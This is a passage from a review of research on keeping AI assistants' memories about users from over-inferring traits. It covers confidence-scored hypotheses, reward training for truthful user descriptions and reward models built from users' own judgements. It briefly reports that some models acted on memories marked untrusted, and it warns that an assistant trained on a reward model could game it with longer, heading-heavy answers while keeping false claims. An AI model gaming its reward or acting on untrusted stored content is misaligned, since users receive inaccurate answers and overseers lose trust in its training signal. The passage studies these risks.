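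Some newer models follow labels more reliably. In a security test, *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and Gemini never acted on a memory marked as untrusted when they had no other information, while Llama often did. Neither this test nor Kwon's used the labels "stated", "inferred" and "unsupported", or counted claims about what a person is like, so those labels' effect on over-inference is unknown.

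A system can also record how confident it is in each note. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreCoMem*, store guesses about traits as hypotheses with a starting confidence between 0.50 and 0.59. A hypothesis becomes a fact only when its confidence reaches 0.80. Each supporting remark raises the confidence according to

new confidence = old confidence + strength of support × (1 − old confidence)

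In PreCoMem, a guess with a confidence score of 0.55 rises to 0.69, 0.78 and then 0.85 after three supporting remarks of strength 0.3, at which point the system treats it as a fact. Without support, the score falls over time. On LoCoMo, a benchmark for memory of long conversations, PreCoMem answered 85.1% of questions correctly with GPT-4.1, compared with 84.0% for the next-best system. This suggests that storing guesses separately needn't make memory less accurate, but the benchmark doesn't measure over-inference.

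The method could also fail when a person repeats a remark, because the model decides how strongly each mention supports a hypothesis. If Maya mentioned her psychology course three times and the model counted each mention as separate evidence of expertise, it would treat its guess as a fact, even though all three remarks described the same single year.

### Training models to stay close to the evidence

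Instructions and labels depend on the model following them. Neplenbroek and colleagues had some success with steering, but a developer would need access to the model's activations and a suitable probe for each trait. Training can instead change what the model tends to write by rewarding descriptions that the evidence supports.

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs*, used language models to describe users from records of what they had searched for, clicked on or bought. One model summarised each person's activity, and another grouped the summaries and described the kind of user each group suggested. Every description had to list the summaries that supported it. A third model scored candidate descriptions, and training made the high-scoring ones more likely.

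The score included how well the evidence fitted the description, how closely related the pieces of evidence were, and truthfulness, which they defined as

truthfulness = ½ × (score for the label + average score for the supporting details)

Half of the truthfulness score depends on the label, so accurate details can't fully make up for an exaggerated one. If a judge gave "psychology expert" 0.2 and the details about Maya's course 0.9, the truthfulness score would be 0.55.

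In one example, the untrained model called a user a "practical homemaker and household manager". After training, the description became "household shopper with frequent Costco use", which stays much closer to what the person did. GPT-5.1 scored the truthfulness of descriptions of people who weren't in the training data:

| Source of the records | Trained Gemma 3 27B | Claude 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
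| Korean online service | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Shopping site | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Web searches | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Claude and GPT-5.1 received only a prompt, so the comparison shows the value of training for this task, not that Gemma is a better model overall. Removing the truthfulness reward lowered Gemma's score on the Korean data from 0.89 to 0.84, so the other rewards probably contributed to the improvement too.

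The more truthful descriptions were also more useful. Choi and colleagues used each description to rank items the user might choose the following week. On the Korean data, the share of descriptions with at least one correct item in the top 100 rose from 50% to 74% after training. This is good evidence that accuracy and usefulness can improve together, at least for predicting clicks. The training did not cover conversations or passing remarks like "With your expertise". The judge also checked the descriptions against model-written summaries, not the original records, so it could miss errors in the summaries.

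### Learning from the people described

A developer could also train an assistant on users' own judgements of the replies written for them. Maya would know that she isn't an expert, but a hired rater might never check. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected such judgements from 87 people, who compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair used notes about them.

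When models had an ordinary instruction to use notes where relevant, people preferred the answer with notes 38.7% of the time and the answer without them 41.9% of the time. The rest were ties. When the instruction encouraged models to use notes whenever possible, people preferred the answer with notes 34.6% of the time and the one without them 49.3% of the time. The researchers had selected pairs in which the notes made a large difference, so these results don't describe typical replies.

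Automatic judges favoured answers with personal details much more often than people did. In pairs where people had a strong preference, people chose the answer with notes 45% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-5.2 and 81% for a publicly available reward model. Training an assistant to score well with either judge could therefore make it personalise more than users want.

The researchers built a reward model from users' own choices. It scores the difference between two answers on about a dozen features and learns how much weight to give each. It predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among people whose choices weren't in its training data, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2. The reward model's 72.8% is close to the limit set by the users' consistency, since they repeated a strong preference 73.9% of the time when asked again three days later.

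Using this model for training carries a risk. It penalises unwarranted assumptions about the user, but gives more weight to headings and length. A typical difference (one standard deviation) in the number of headings nearly doubled the odds that people would prefer the answer with notes, while the same difference in unwarranted assumptions reduced them by about 18%. An assistant trained to maximise the model's score might learn to write longer answers with more headings and keep some of its false claims. The researchers have not yet used the model to train an assistant.

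### Keeping a guess but marking it

Removing every inference would also make personalisation less useful. If Maya asks why customers prefer the middle of three cake sizes, an assistant that guesses she knows some psychology can skip the basics. Under a strict rule against guessing, it would have to explain every term or question her before each answer. Hannoon and colleagues' strict instruction had a similar drawback, as it left more helpful notes unused.

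An assistant can use a guess without stating it as fact by telling the user what it assumed and why. For example, it might write, "You mentioned a year of psychology, so I've used the term 'anchoring' without explaining it. Would a definition help?" The user can then easily correct the guess. This is more informative than adding "perhaps", since models' hedges are a poor guide to their confidence. Doing this in every reply would be tiresome, so the assistant should do it only when the guess changes the answer.

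Many people seem willing to see such guesses. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues built a tool that draws inferences from a person's ChatGPT history and shows the messages behind each one. Eighteen regular users examined 215 inferences about themselves. On average, they were more curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Sometimes the inference misrepresented them, and sometimes it was accurate but they didn't want the system to have it or use it that way. Labelling an inference as a guess helps when it misrepresents someone, but it doesn't help when the person objects to the system having or using an accurate inference.

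The study was small, and people who volunteer to inspect a chatbot's inferences about them may be more tolerant of those inferences than someone who came for help with a notice. Participants were also much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's own provider using them.

Even a guess labelled as a guess can become a nuisance if the assistant never drops it. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one user of an AI companion said it treated them as introverted in every situation, though they were sometimes outgoing. Another had often confided in the AI, which inferred that they wanted a listener more than advice. They objected, "I do not need him to be a listener." The first user said explicit corrections could help. If Maya asks for a definition of anchoring, the assistant should therefore explain the word and also revise its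 estimate of what she knows.
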